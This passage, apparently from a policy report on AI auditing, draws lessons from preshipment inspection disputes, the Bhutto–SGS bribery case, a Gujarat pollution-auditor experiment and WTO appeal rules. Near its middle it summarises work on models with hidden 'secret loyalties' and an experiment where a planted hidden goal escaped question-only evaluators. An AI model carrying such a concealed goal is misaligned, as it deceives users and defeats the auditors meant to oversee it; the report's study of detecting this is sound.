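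Bureau Veritas had similar trouble with the same ministry. Its subsidiary BIVAC, which had won a contract alongside SGS, told ICSID that it had made some 70,000 inspections and that 19 of its 35 invoices, worth about $22 million, were unpaid. BIVAC also complained that the ministry had listed the outstanding invoices in August 1999 and that a series of reviews and audits of BIVAC's services had followed.

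Both companies filed claims in 2007. SGS won in February 2012, and UNCTAD's *SGS v. Paraguay* lists an award of $39.0 million on a claim of $61.5 million. Paraguay applied to have the award annulled that June, thirteen years after the contract ended, according to ICSID. BIVAC's case ended in August 2014 without a ruling on liability. UNCTAD's *Bureau Veritas v. Paraguay* lists a claim of $36.1 million and a second figure of $21.0 million, presumably the settlement.

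SGS could survive years without payment because government work was a small part of its business. It told the tribunal that it had spent about $2.9 million on the Paraguay case. Few specialist AI assessors could go unpaid for years. A law that has the government pay AI auditors would protect them better if it set the money aside before the work began, rather than making them wait for each year's budget.

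### An experiment with pollution auditors

There is little direct evidence from customs on what happens when the party being inspected hires the inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required each of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to both the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

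Plants and auditors both told the researchers that plants could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants outside the reform later reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

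The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had funded. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
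- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

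Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good.

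The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not eliminate them. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39 percent of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come merely from the more honest firms joining the reform.

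The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed group's plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because an honest report put only the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

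Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Bonuses for accuracy began a year later, which allows a rough estimate of their effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues think the bonuses had a separate effect, but they did not randomise the timing, so another change that season could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped. When colleges began repeat checks at plants still under the old rules, auditors who had recently been checked there became more accurate.

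They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Even with those checks, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business unless auditors were assigned at random. Gujarat therefore doesn't prove that a central fund alone makes auditors honest.

The result applies best to AI tests that somebody else can repeat, such as whether a model will write working attack code. Test results clustered just short of a developer's own danger threshold would be a warning sign, like the readings just under Gujarat's pollution limits. The result applies less well to judgments of overall risk, where two honest assessors could disagree. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor must put effort into getting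 to know a client, as in financial auditing.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation, using only invented figures, shows why an auditor might slant a report and what each part of the Gujarat package could change.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer has broken its safety rules. The auditor expects $5 million in future fees from this developer. Reporting the problem raises the chance of losing those fees by 40 percentage points, so honesty has an expected cost of $2 million:

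0.40 × $5 million = $2 million

If the auditor passes the developer anyway, there is a 5 percent chance that the truth comes out and costs the auditor $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of a false pass is $1 million:

0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

The auditor comes out $1 million ahead by passing the developer, even without a bribe or threat. If an outside body assigns auditors, the developer cannot take away future fees, so an honest report no longer costs the auditor $2 million and becomes the cheaper choice by $1 million.

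Repeat checks raise the expected cost of a false pass. Suppose the developer still chooses its auditor, but an independent team repeats one audit in five and always exposes a false pass. The chance of exposure rises from 5 to 24 percent, and the expected cost to $4.8 million. In this example, that is enough to deter a false pass without changing who pays the auditor. But the checks deter only auditors with enough to lose. If exposure costs the auditor only $2 million, the expected cost is $480,000, and a false pass is profitable again.

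Assignment alone doesn't stop an auditor on a flat fee from saving money by not looking very hard. The first calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the auditor has already found the problem. If skipping the difficult work saves the auditor more than the $1 million it expects to lose from a false pass, it has a reason to skip that work. Gujarat's repeat checks and accuracy bonuses dealt with laziness as well as favouritism.

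### Must developer-paid auditors do worse?

The evidence suggests that letting a firm choose and replace its auditor does more damage than having the firm pay. Gujarat's plants could choose an auditor, bargain over the price and hire somebody else the next year. Importers who paid a monopoly inspector could do none of these things. An AI developer could likewise be made to pay for an auditor picked by a regulator, and that auditor would have little reason to please the developer. Auditors paid by developers therefore need not do worse than inspectors paid by governments.

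Defenders of developer-paid auditing can also point to reputation, since investors and insurers may soon ignore the reports of a firm that sells false passes. There is some support for this even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found in related work that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. The researchers think reputation should work better in markets with a few large firms, but they add that American experience shows concentration alone does not keep reports reliable. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake.

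Reputation was not a sure safeguard in customs either. Dequiedt and colleagues note that big inspection companies were also accused of corruption, as in Pakistan. They doubt that the hope of future contracts was enough to keep a company honest, because governments were supposed to need inspection only for a time. In AI, a false pass also has to be discovered before it can damage the auditor's reputation. A badly controlled model may cause no visible harm for years, and in that time its auditor would look as competent as one that had done the work.

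Liability could make up for some of this if courts or regulators made negligent auditors pay. Government clients sometimes demanded little protection. Paraguay required SGS to post a bond of $250,000, about five days' fees judging by its unpaid invoices, and the contract freed SGS from any claim filed more than a year after it issued a certificate. An AI auditor could face much tougher terms, but it could not pay out more than its assets and insurance. A small firm would therefore lose about the same amount whether the model it wrongly passed caused $50 million in damage or $5 billion.

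An auditor paid by the developer might well do better than a government-paid inspector whose reports nobody tests, if others regularly repeat the auditor's work and a false pass would bring a heavy penalty. The Illinois ban on result-based fees stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but without repeat checks, an auditor who fears being replaced still has a reason to be lenient.

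## How inspection contracts were won

If the assessed party does not choose its auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment, somebody else has to. In preshipment inspection, a minister or a central bank usually chose the inspection company, and a single contract could be worth tens of millions of dollars. A Swiss investigation of Pakistan's contracts produced an unusually detailed account of how companies competed to win them, although no conviction based on it stands today.

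### Pakistan's two contracts

On 30 July 2003, the Geneva investigating magistrate Daniel Devaud issued an order finding Benazir Bhutto, twice prime minister of Pakistan, guilty of money laundering. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2003) printed the text. Devaud relied heavily on the inspection companies' own letters, memos and bills. His order contains the findings of one magistrate, not a trial court, and Bhutto and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari, denied the charges and contested it.

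Cotecna won its first Pakistani contract at the beginning of 1990, during Bhutto's first term. Devaud found that Cotecna passed on more than $1.2 million, 6 percent of what Pakistan paid it, to Mariston Securities, a British Virgin Islands company that belonged to Bhutto's mother. Bhutto lost office in August 1990, according to the Indian magazine Frontline, and Pakistan ended the contract at the end of 1991.

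The next government opened the contract to international bids in 1992, and the Central Board of Revenue, Pakistan's tax authority, signed a letter of intent with SGS. But the two sides had not signed a contract when Bhutto returned to power in autumn 1993.

SGS bought a majority of its rival Cotecna in 1991, held 90 percent by 1993 and acquired the rest in June 1994. Cotecna evidently still pursued government work for itself, because SGS managers wrote about it as a competitor. An SGS memo from December 1993 described Zardari as the unofficial deputy prime minister and Cotecna's agent as one of his friends. In February 1994, another manager wrote that civil servants would not be making the decision. He advised that "quick access and cultivation of the top is required" if SGS wanted to counter Cotecna's influence.

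Hans Fischer, who ran SGS's government contracts division, approached Jens Schlegelmilch, a Geneva lawyer who had long advised the Bhutto family. In agreements dated 11 March 1994, SGS promised commissions if it won the contract. A week later Schlegelmilch flew to Pakistan at Bhutto's invitation. On 29 June, Cotecna wrote four letters promising a share of everything Pakistan paid under an inspection contract, including any renewals, if Pakistan awarded the contract within six months. In one of them, Cotecna made the promise on behalf of SGS.

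In June, Zardari directed meetings in Islamabad between Pakistani officials and the two companies. When investigators asked SGS's local manager why Zardari had organised them, he said he assumed that a political decision needed a politician. On 29 September 1994, Bhutto, who was also finance minister, awarded the contract to SGS and Cotecna over the customs service's opposition. The two companies split the work equally, according to the country the goods came from.

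The table shows the commission rates and the payments that Devaud traced between May 1995 and September 1997.

| Recipient | Owner, according to Devaud | Share of SGS's receipts | Share of Cotecna's receipts | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomer Finance, which replaced Mariston | Zardari and Bhutto | 6% | 6% | $8,190,085 |
| Nassam Overseas | The then husband of Bhutto's sister | 3% | 3% | $3,807,338 |
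| Jens Schlegelmilch | – | 1% | 1.25% | $1,538,014 |

The two offshore companies received $11,997,423 between them. Commissions were about a tenth of what SGS and Cotecna received from Pakistan, which implies that Pakistan paid the two firms roughly $130 million.

### What the commissions cost Pakistan

In the second part of the order, also printed by Dawn, Devaud argued that SGS and Cotecna would not have paid so much without getting something in return. He reasoned that if they could afford the commissions, an honest prime minister could have obtained the same sum for Pakistan as a discount on their bills.

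The lost discount may have done less harm than a conflict of interest in judging the inspectors' work. According to ICSID, the contract required SGS to report each month how much extra duty its work had brought in, and provided for an appraisal after the first full financial year. But if Devaud was right, the family of the minister responsible for judging that work received a share of the companies' fees. The family would earn more if the companies billed more and kept the contract longer, whether or not the inspections were any good. SGS and Pakistan later complained about each other's performance, but no tribunal decided who was right.

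The customs service's opposition is weak evidence that the award was improper, because a corrupt service would have had as much reason to object as an honest one. Customs officers also fiercely opposed inspection in Bangladesh, where Mikuriya reports that they saw it as a threat to their authority and jobs.

### How the criminal cases ended

Devaud could not charge anybody with paying the bribes because Switzerland did not punish the bribery of foreign officials until 1 May 2000, more than two years after the last payment he traced. Laundering the proceeds of a serious crime committed abroad was already illegal, and Devaud treated Bhutto's handling of the contract as such a crime. He gave her a suspended sentence of 180 days and ordered the repayment of about $12 million to Pakistan. Zardari received an almost identical order.

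Devaud's order never became final. Such an order did so only if nobody objected within 14 days, and the couple appealed that August, according to Swissinfo's *Bhutto appeals against Swiss sentence*. Frontline reports that a Geneva court heard the appeal in November 2003, rejected the couple's procedural objections and sent the case to the canton's chief prosecutor.

The Swiss authorities brought another money-laundering charge in 2004, but they still had to show that the money came from a crime in Pakistan. In 2007 Bhutto benefited from a Pakistani amnesty, and Pakistan withdrew from the Swiss case against the couple. The Swiss dropped the charges against her after her assassination that December.

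In August 2008, the prosecutor, Daniel Zappelli, closed the case against Zardari too, Swissinfo's *Swiss drop charges against Bhutto's widower* reported. Pakistan's attorney general had told him that the couple had done nothing illegal and that the charges were politically motivated, according to Dawn. Devaud thought the investigation should have continued anyway, Expatica's *Swiss judge upset over dropped Zardari probe* (2008) reported. Pakistan renewed its request in November 2012 on the orders of its supreme court. The prosecutors refused in February 2013, saying that they had no new evidence and that the time limit had passed, according to The Local's *Swiss refuse graft probe of Pakistan's leader*.

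The case in Pakistan took even longer. In April 1999 the Lahore High Court sentenced the couple to five years in prison and fined them $8.6 million, but the supreme court annulled that judgment in 2001 and ordered a new decision. On 24 November 2015 an Islamabad court acquitted Zardari because the prosecution had only photocopies, according to Dawn's *Zardari acquitted in SGS-Cotecna corruption cases* (2015). A former official testified that he had brought the original records from Switzerland and handed them to a court in Lahore, but nobody could find them. The Islamabad High Court dismissed the prosecution's appeals on 20 October 2022, a day after prosecutors asked to withdraw them, according to Dawn's *IHC dismisses NAB appeals against Zardari's acquittals* (2022).

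Neither Bhutto nor Zardari has a standing conviction in the case. But the Swiss case closed without a trial and the Pakistani one failed for lack of original documents, so neither outcome settles whether the payments bought the contract.

### SGS v. Pakistan

SGS dismissed Fischer in September 1997, after the payments came to light. Fischer had signed SGS's agreements of March 1994, but Robert Massey had signed Cotecna's letters, so the arrangement had not depended on Fischer alone.

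On 12 December 1996, after Bhutto had lost office for the second time, Pakistan's government gave notice that it would end the inspection contract on 11 March 1997. The contract let either side leave on three months' notice, without proving wrongdoing, once the first year's appraisal was complete.

SGS argued that the termination was invalid and sued in Geneva in January 1998. The first court held that the contract required arbitration in Pakistan, and two higher courts held that Pakistan, as a sovereign state, was immune from the suit. Pakistan began arbitration in Islamabad in September 2000, two months before the last of these rulings. SGS responded with counterclaims, including $8.4 million for unpaid invoices and $213 million for damage to its reputation from accusations it called false and politically motivated. SGS valued the damage to its reputation at about 25 times its unpaid invoices,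 although claimants have reason to exaggerate.

In October 2001, SGS took the dispute to ICSID under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Pakistan, in which each state promised to honour its commitments to the other's investors. SGS argued that this promise turned any breach of its contract into a breach of the treaty. The tribunal rejected the argument on 6 August 2003, a week after Devaud's order, because it saw no clear evidence that the two states had intended such a broad effect. IISD's *SGS v. Pakistan* (2011) explains that the tribunal could still hear claims that Pakistan had broken the treaty, but not claims that it had broken only the contract.

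Within a week, the Pakistani press reported that SGS wanted to settle, as in Dawn's *SGS offers out-of-court settlement* (2003). International Arbitration Forum's *SGS Société Générale de Surveillance S.A. v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* lists a note on settlement dated 5 May 2004, and UNCTAD records that the tribunal ended the case on 23 May. The tribunal never ruled on whether Pakistan had lawfully ended the contract.

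The notice clause therefore helped Pakistan more than the prosecutions did. Pakistan used it to remove the inspectors in three months, while the criminal cases lasted more than twenty years and produced no lasting conviction.

### Was Pakistan typical?

We cannot infer from one documented scandal how often companies paid for contracts. Devaud's findings cover two awards in Pakistan, but both involved Cotecna and the same family, so the awards are not independent examples.

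According to Mikuriya, inspection companies in Kenya that were losing their currency-control work lobbied to do customs inspections instead, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund advised on the design of the 1994 contracts. In Bangladesh, the two lenders made inspection a condition of a loan. Neither of Mikuriya's accounts involves secret commissions, although the companies gained from the lenders' influence in both countries.

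The lack of similar cases outside Pakistan is only weak evidence that other contracts were won without bribes, because secret commissions seldom leave public traces. The Pakistani payments came to light because a new government, which had a political motive for investigating its predecessor, asked Switzerland for help in 1997. Governments that stayed in power had less reason to ask. Switzerland, home of the two companies, also had no law against paying such bribes for most of the period when inspection was spreading.

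Pakistan's second contract followed an open tender that SGS had apparently won. A government does not have to sign a contract with the winner of a tender, and in the memo of February 1994 the SGS manager was looking for a way around this problem. A company in that position may feel it has to pay for a contract it has already earned, especially if it believes a competitor is paying.

### Tenders and regional shares

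Kenya awarded contracts by competitive tender in four rounds between 1994 and 2005, each time to two or three companies. The winners changed, and only Cotecna won work in all four rounds.

In 1994 Kenya divided inspections among three companies by where the goods came from. SGS inspected goods from Asia and Africa, Cotecna those from Britain, Ireland and the Americas, and Bureau Veritas those from Europe and the Middle East. Mikuriya writes that people believed such a split would create competition. The split did stop importers from choosing their inspector, but each company had its region to itself until the next tender. SGS also owned Cotecna in the second half of 1994, so the three firms had only two owners. A government that wanted to replace SGS with an independent company, or to check its work against one, could not use Cotecna during that time.

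Bangladesh initially made preshipment inspection optional. From 1993, importers who chose to use it could pick any company from an official list. Inspection companies then competed to offer low valuations, according to Faizul Chowdhury, whose research Mikuriya cites. The world price of cardamom stayed between $4,500 and $5,000 a tonne, but the price in the inspectors' reports fell from $4,541 in February 1995 to $2,415 by June and $1,015 three weeks later. Importers who had not used an inspection company could then cite the certified prices as proof that their own low declarations were genuine. The government narrowed the range of goods that the scheme covered and virtually abandoned it in 1997.

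In 2000 Bangladesh made inspection compulsory and gave each of three companies a monopoly on inspections in part of the world. It also introduced penalties for false reports, and its revenue board imposed some substantial ones. Importers could no longer choose their inspector, but complaints about delay and fraud continued.

Replacing the companies also proved difficult. Their contracts expired in July 2003, but the government extended them several times before calling for new bids in August 2005. Business groups and lenders supported the extensions, partly because importers feared harassment by customs officers if inspection ended. The finance minister doubted that the country still needed the companies, but nobody had audited their work, so neither side could prove its case. Four companies won contracts through the 2005 tender, and three of them received another two years in 2008.

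In the late 1990s, members of a World Trade Organization working party agreed that a few firms dominated the inspection market and that competition was insufficient, but they could not agree to recommend that client governments always use competitive bidding. The World Bank economist Mark Dutz, whom Mikuriya cites, pointed to the cost of entering the market. The established companies had already paid for their worldwide office networks and their electronic systems for exchanging customs documents, and a newcomer would have to match them. Even a fair tender might therefore attract only the same few bidders.

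### Who should choose an AI auditor?

When a developer hires its own auditor, as the Illinois law allows, there is no official to bribe, but the developer can look for a lenient auditor, as importers could in Bangladesh before 1997. As with the cardamom prices, one lenient report could also weaken others, because a developer asked for better evidence could point to a competitor that had passed without it.

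Governments could license AI auditors, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, which can keep out incompetent firms. But developers might still choose among the licensed auditors, just as Bangladesh's importers chose from an officially approved list. In that case, licensing will discourage leniency only if somebody checks the audits and can withdraw licences. Auditors then have a reason to court the officials who hold that power, because those officials decide whether they stay in business.

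If a public body appointed the auditor for each developer, officials would have even more influence. An AI audit would probably cost far less than Pakistan's contract was worth, so an auditor would have less money to buy an appointment with. The developer would be the greater danger. According to Devaud, the money in Pakistan came from the inspectors, but in AI it could come from the company under inspection. A developer might lose a product launch worth billions of dollars if a strict auditor found a serious problem, and it could lobby for a gentler one.

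Drawing the auditor at random would leave the official less room to grant favours, but someone would still decide which firms entered the draw. In a field with few qualified auditors, that decision could matter more than the draw. If only three firms could do the work, a developer could choose its auditor by getting the other two excluded for conflicts of interest. The regulator would also need to know who owned and funded each auditor, so that it didn't mistake two branches of one business for competitors, as a government could have done with SGS and Cotecna.

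Pakistan's notice clause would be useful in an AI audit contract too, because a regulator could end an appointment at short notice without waiting for a criminal court. But an official could use the same power to remove an auditor who had written an unwelcome report. Fixed terms and published reasons for dismissal would make that harder, though they would also keep some bad auditors in place longer.

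Officials can have interests of their own even if they don't take bribes. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, worry about AI models with a "secret loyalty", which somebody has trained to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling users. They argue that the US executive branch has good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developer or a foreign power, but not for models that favour the executive itself. Yet every US institution now able to check models for secret loyalties belongs to that branch.

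The executive branch can also pressure developers, because it buys their products, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading developers worth up to $200 million each. Dillingham and colleagues think that a developer might bias a model without being ordered to, simply to please the government as its customer and regulator. They give no example involving an AI model. Their closest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court ruled that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked the right to sue, without deciding whether the government had broken the law.

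As a remedy, Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team under Congress with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Pakistan's case supports the basic idea of sending findings to a second recipient, since the same person awarded the contract and headed the ministry that was supposed to benefit from it. Members of Congress have their own interests, but a president who wanted to hide a finding would have to persuade people outside the executive branch.

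Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to test the commercial models that officials already use. This would avoid official appointments, but evidence they cite suggests that such testing might not find much. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to uncover it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the goal eluded the team that, like most outside evaluators, could only question the model.

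## How prices were checked and how exporters contested the results

An inspection company under contract had to decide thousands of times a year whether the price on an invoice was believable. A wrong decision could cost an exporter part of its payment, or let an importer cheat the client government. American exporters' many complaints about these decisions prompted a federal investigation in 1986. The world trade rules that followed let exporters appeal to an independent panel, but they have hardly used it.

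### The range of acceptable prices

In the 1980s, the companies compared each invoice with the export market price, the price that sellers in the supplying country generally charged for such goods. According to a 1987 study by Hamilton and colleagues, the company worked out the range of prevailing prices on a reference date and checked whether the shipment's price fell within it. SGS looked for a price "within reasonable limits" of the market, which left the company to judge how wide the range should be. The companies generally skipped the comparison in centrally planned economies, where the state set export prices.

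According to its later guide for exporters, SGS first looked for comparison prices in other shipments of identical or similar goods to the same country. If it found none, it used quotations, price lists and the opinions of trade experts. In the 1980s, exporters seldom learned how the company had arrived at its price range. Chemical manufacturers said that inspection companies often set the range arbitrarily and did not fully explain the formula.

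Under this method, an inspection company could reject an honest seller's price. Hamilton and colleagues noted that a rejection did not require any evidence of false invoicing or hidden fees. A price above the range might conceal capital flight, but it might also reflect a rushed order or a buyer who bargained badly.

### One invoice

In a hypothetical example, an American factory sells 500 pumps to a buyer in Ghana for $240 each, or $120,000 in all. The inspection company finds that comparable American pumps sell for export at $190 to $215. The invoice price is $25 a pump above the top of that range, so the company invites the factory to justify it.

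The factory replies that the buyer ordered corrosion-proof seals, which add $12 to the price of a pump. The company checks the technical literature and agrees. That leaves $13 a pump unexplained:

$240 − ($215 + $12) = $13

The factory can cut its price by $6,500 and collect $113,500 with a Clean Report of Findings. If it refuses, it may get a non-negotiable report. Refusing is especially risky if the pumps are already at sea.

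Under a customs contract, the company would look for a price that was too low. If the importer declares $150 a pump, the order is valued at $75,000 and the 20 percent duty is $15,000. If the company substitutes $190, the bottom of its range, the value rises to $95,000 and the importer pays $19,000 in duty, which is $4,000 more.

A range also leaves room for moderate cheating. If the importer really paid $215 a pump but declares $190, the declaration passes and the importer saves $2,500 in duty. A narrower range would catch more false declarations like this but would also reject more genuine bargains. Under its guide, SGS gave importers the benefit of the doubt and accepted any declared value at or above the lowest price in the range. It also accepted the declared value if its database held nothing comparable.

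### The 1987 investigation

In September 1986, four Florida trade groups filed an unfair-trade complaint against Ecuador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Paraguay and Venezuela. According to Rome, the groups put the added costs at more than $150 million and warned that SGS had so many client countries that it could fix world commodity prices. They withdrew the complaint after the US Trade Representative announced a plan that included an investigation by the International Trade Commission.

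The commission sent questionnaires to 600 exporters and got usable data from 401. About 70 percent strongly objected to preshipment inspection, and 19 percent commented favourably. But exporters reported that inspectors judged the price too high in only 3.5 percent of inspected shipments. The table shows how those disputes ended.

| Outcome | Share of disputed shipments |
|---|---|
| The exporter sent more documents and the company accepted the original price | 66.8% |
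| The exporter lowered the price | 19.5% |
| The exporter received a non-negotiable report | 4.9% |
| The exporter cancelled the shipment | 1.1% |
| Other | 7.7% |

Both sides could find support in these figures. The companies evidently listened to explanations, but in two cases out of three they had questioned a price that they later accepted. The price reductions, which came to 10.5 percent of the value of the affected shipments, are harder to interpret. Some exporters may have removed padding that the importer had requested, while others may have lowered an honest price to avoid an argument.

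Many exporters had little choice by the time they learned that their prices were in dispute. Only 29 percent of those with disputed prices found out during the preliminary price check. Another 35 percent found out when they presented their final documents, normally after loading the goods, and 29 percent after shipment. At a meeting of exporters in November 1986, some asked why SGS could not review a price before the parties signed the contract. Robert Wareham, an SGS executive, replied that this would amount to price fixing.

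The companies said that less than 1 percent of the $2.9 billion in American exports they inspected in 1986 failed to receive a Clean Report of Findings. The power to withhold the report still mattered because payment depended on it, and most exporters supplied the missing documents or cut the price before the company had to refuse.

Delay was a more common problem than a rejected price. Exporters said inspection delayed 40 percent of inspected shipments, by an average of 20 days. One shipment from Paper Corp., a Cincinnati exporter, waited four weeks while the company paid for storage, and the company stopped selling to Venezuela. Inspectors sometimes lost papers or failed to arrive on the agreed day, but each happened in fewer than 2 percent of inspected shipments.

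Hamilton and colleagues estimated that inspection cost exporters an average of $527 a shipment, or 1.3 percent of its value. The percentage was highest for small shipments because telephone calls and couriers cost about the same whatever the goods were worth. The inspection companies reported price reductions of $35 million in 1986, about 1.2 percent of the value of the American exports they inspected. The cost to exporters was therefore about as large as the reported savings, which leave out any fraud that inspection deterred.

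Exporters also worried about business secrets. Inspectors asked for copies of letters of credit and details of agents' commissions. Chemical manufacturers objected to requests for product formulas, individual customers' prices and explanations of how they had calculated a price. The investigators found no apparent contractual duty on the inspection companies to keep this material confidential. West Germany and Switzerland legally restricted inspectors' access to such information, so American firms may have had to reveal more than their competitors in those countries.

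During the investigation, SGS asked the commission for the names of the exporters that had received the questionnaire. The commission refused. Exporters suspected that SGS wanted to retaliate against its critics, while SGS said it wanted only to check that the sample was balanced.

### How the companies and client governments replied

Robert Burgess, who headed SGS's government programmes division, dismissed the survey as predictable because many exporters would prefer importing countries to have no controls. He said delays for American exporters had virtually disappeared in 1987. The Christian Science Monitor's *US firms unhappy with export inspections* quotes him as saying that many of the statistics were outdated or incorrect and that the report showed why inspection was necessary.

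Burgess's concern about bias was reasonable, because the questionnaire recorded exporters' own accounts and exporters had an interest in weaker controls. But their answers agreed with the inspection companies' figures on how rarely a shipment failed to get a Clean Report, which is some reason to take their other answers seriously.

Exporters could not see the price comparisons that inspection companies made, so they had no way to prove that a company had made the wrong one. Wareham said that SGS did not compare prices across national borders, but several exporters at the November meeting said they knew from experience that it did. Paper Corp. reported that Bureau Veritas had told it not to make a profit of more than 5 percent, which would have been a check on profits rather than on the market price.

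The companies also argued that their work was consistent with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade at the time, and that countries short of foreign currency would qualify for exemptions anyway. Client governments mostly defended the programmes, as Zaire did when it told negotiators about bricks that had been shipped as cloth. At least twelve of these governments let their own authorities hear appeals against an inspection company's findings. Jamaica announced in April 1987 that it would let its SGS contract expire, and Haiti reduced its programme to a few products.

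Meanwhile, Congress was considering a ban on "extensive or intrusive" inspections in the United States. Indonesia feared that exporting countries would regulate inspectors so heavily that the programmes would fail, and in February 1988 it formally proposed adding inspection to the world trade talks. Rome reports that the American negotiators wanted rules for the companies and a quick way to settle disputes. Both sides therefore had reasons to want an agreement.

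### The prices a company may use

The talks produced the *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection*, which took effect with the new World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Under Article 2.20, an inspection company may reject a contract price only if it can show that it followed the article's rules for comparing prices. The table applies those rules to the American pumps bound for Ghana.

| Comparison price | May the company use it? |
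|---|---|
| Similar American pumps offered for export at about the same time, on competitive and comparable terms | Yes, after subtracting standard discounts |
| The same pumps exported from the United States to another country | Yes, if the company allows for economic differences and does not arbitrarily impose the lowest price |
| Similar pumps exported from Germany | No |
| Pumps made and sold in Ghana | No |
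| The factory's production costs | No |
| An arbitrary or fictitious price | No |

The rule on other destinations allows for firms charging different prices in different markets. *Preshipment inspection* gives the example of an exporter who charges more for shirts in Europe than in Africa. The company must also allow for differences such as order size, quality, delivery terms and special design, so the pump factory would be entitled to its $12 for the seals. The exporter must have an opportunity to explain the price at any stage.

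The bans on using foreign prices and production costs addressed two of the 1986 complaints, but they also removed evidence an inspector might need. A machine built to order may have no comparable export, and an inspection company that cannot show that the price is wrong has to accept it.

Article 2.20 sets no rules for calculating duty, which a footnote leaves to the separate agreement on customs valuation. Under that agreement, customs officers may use an inspection company's price to check an importer's declaration, but they may not automatically charge duty on that price.

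### From a complaint to a binding decision

Article 2.21 requires each inspection company to appoint at least one appeals official in every city or port where it has an administrative office. The exporter describes the transaction and the grievance in writing and suggests a solution. The official must give the complaint "sympathetic consideration" and decide as soon as possible. Under SGS's guide, appeals go to the managing director of the local affiliate, who normally replies within two working days. The limit is ten working days if the case needs more investigation.

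The appeals official works for the company whose decision is in dispute, so Article 4 adds an outside panel. Either side can request a panel two working days after the exporter submits the grievance. The inspection company chooses one member from a list of experts nominated by its industry, and the exporter chooses another from a list nominated by exporters. Neither may choose someone it is affiliated with. A body called the Independent Entity appoints an independent trade expert as chair, and neither side can object to the choice. The inspection companies' federation and the International Chamber of Commerce help run the procedure, according to the WTO.

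The panel decides by majority vote within eight working days of the request, unless both sides agree to extend the deadline. Its decision binds both sides, and the panel divides the costs between them according to the merits of the case. It rules on whether the parties followed the agreement, so it could find that the inspection company had used a forbidden German price or ignored the special seals, but it would not decide what a pump is worth.

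### Why the panel has heard so few cases

The WTO Analytical Index's *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection* (2012) states that the Independent Entity began in 1996 and had settled two disputes. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, published by the US Commerce Department, says nobody has ever brought a complaint. The guide is undated, but it converts 17,500 Swiss francs into about $12,500, a rate the dollar has not reached since about 2003, so its statement was probably written before the first case. The Analytical Index's count of two cases by 2012 is more credible because it is the better source on a WTO body.

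The number is tiny compared with the number of possible disputes. If the exporters in the 1987 survey were typical, the inspection companies checked roughly 70,000 American shipments in 1986, questioned about 2,500 prices as too high and issued about 120 non-negotiable reports over them. These estimates cover only one year and one exporting country.

Exporters gave the Commerce Department three reasons for not complaining: they feared retaliation by the inspection company or its client government, they doubted that a decision would bind the company in later cases, and they thought the procedure cost too much. An exporter must deposit the 17,500 francs when it files. The 1987 figures imply an average shipment of about $40,000, on which a typical price cut would cost the exporter about $4,200. The deposit is three times that, and about twice the $6,500 in the pump dispute. The exporter gets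 back whatever the panel does not spend, and the panel can make the losing side pay, but the agreement has no provision on compensation.

Exporters may also have feared retaliation, because those that sold regularly to a client country would face the same inspection company at the next shipment. The suspicion over SGS's request for names shows that some exporters had this fear, but not that SGS ever retaliated.

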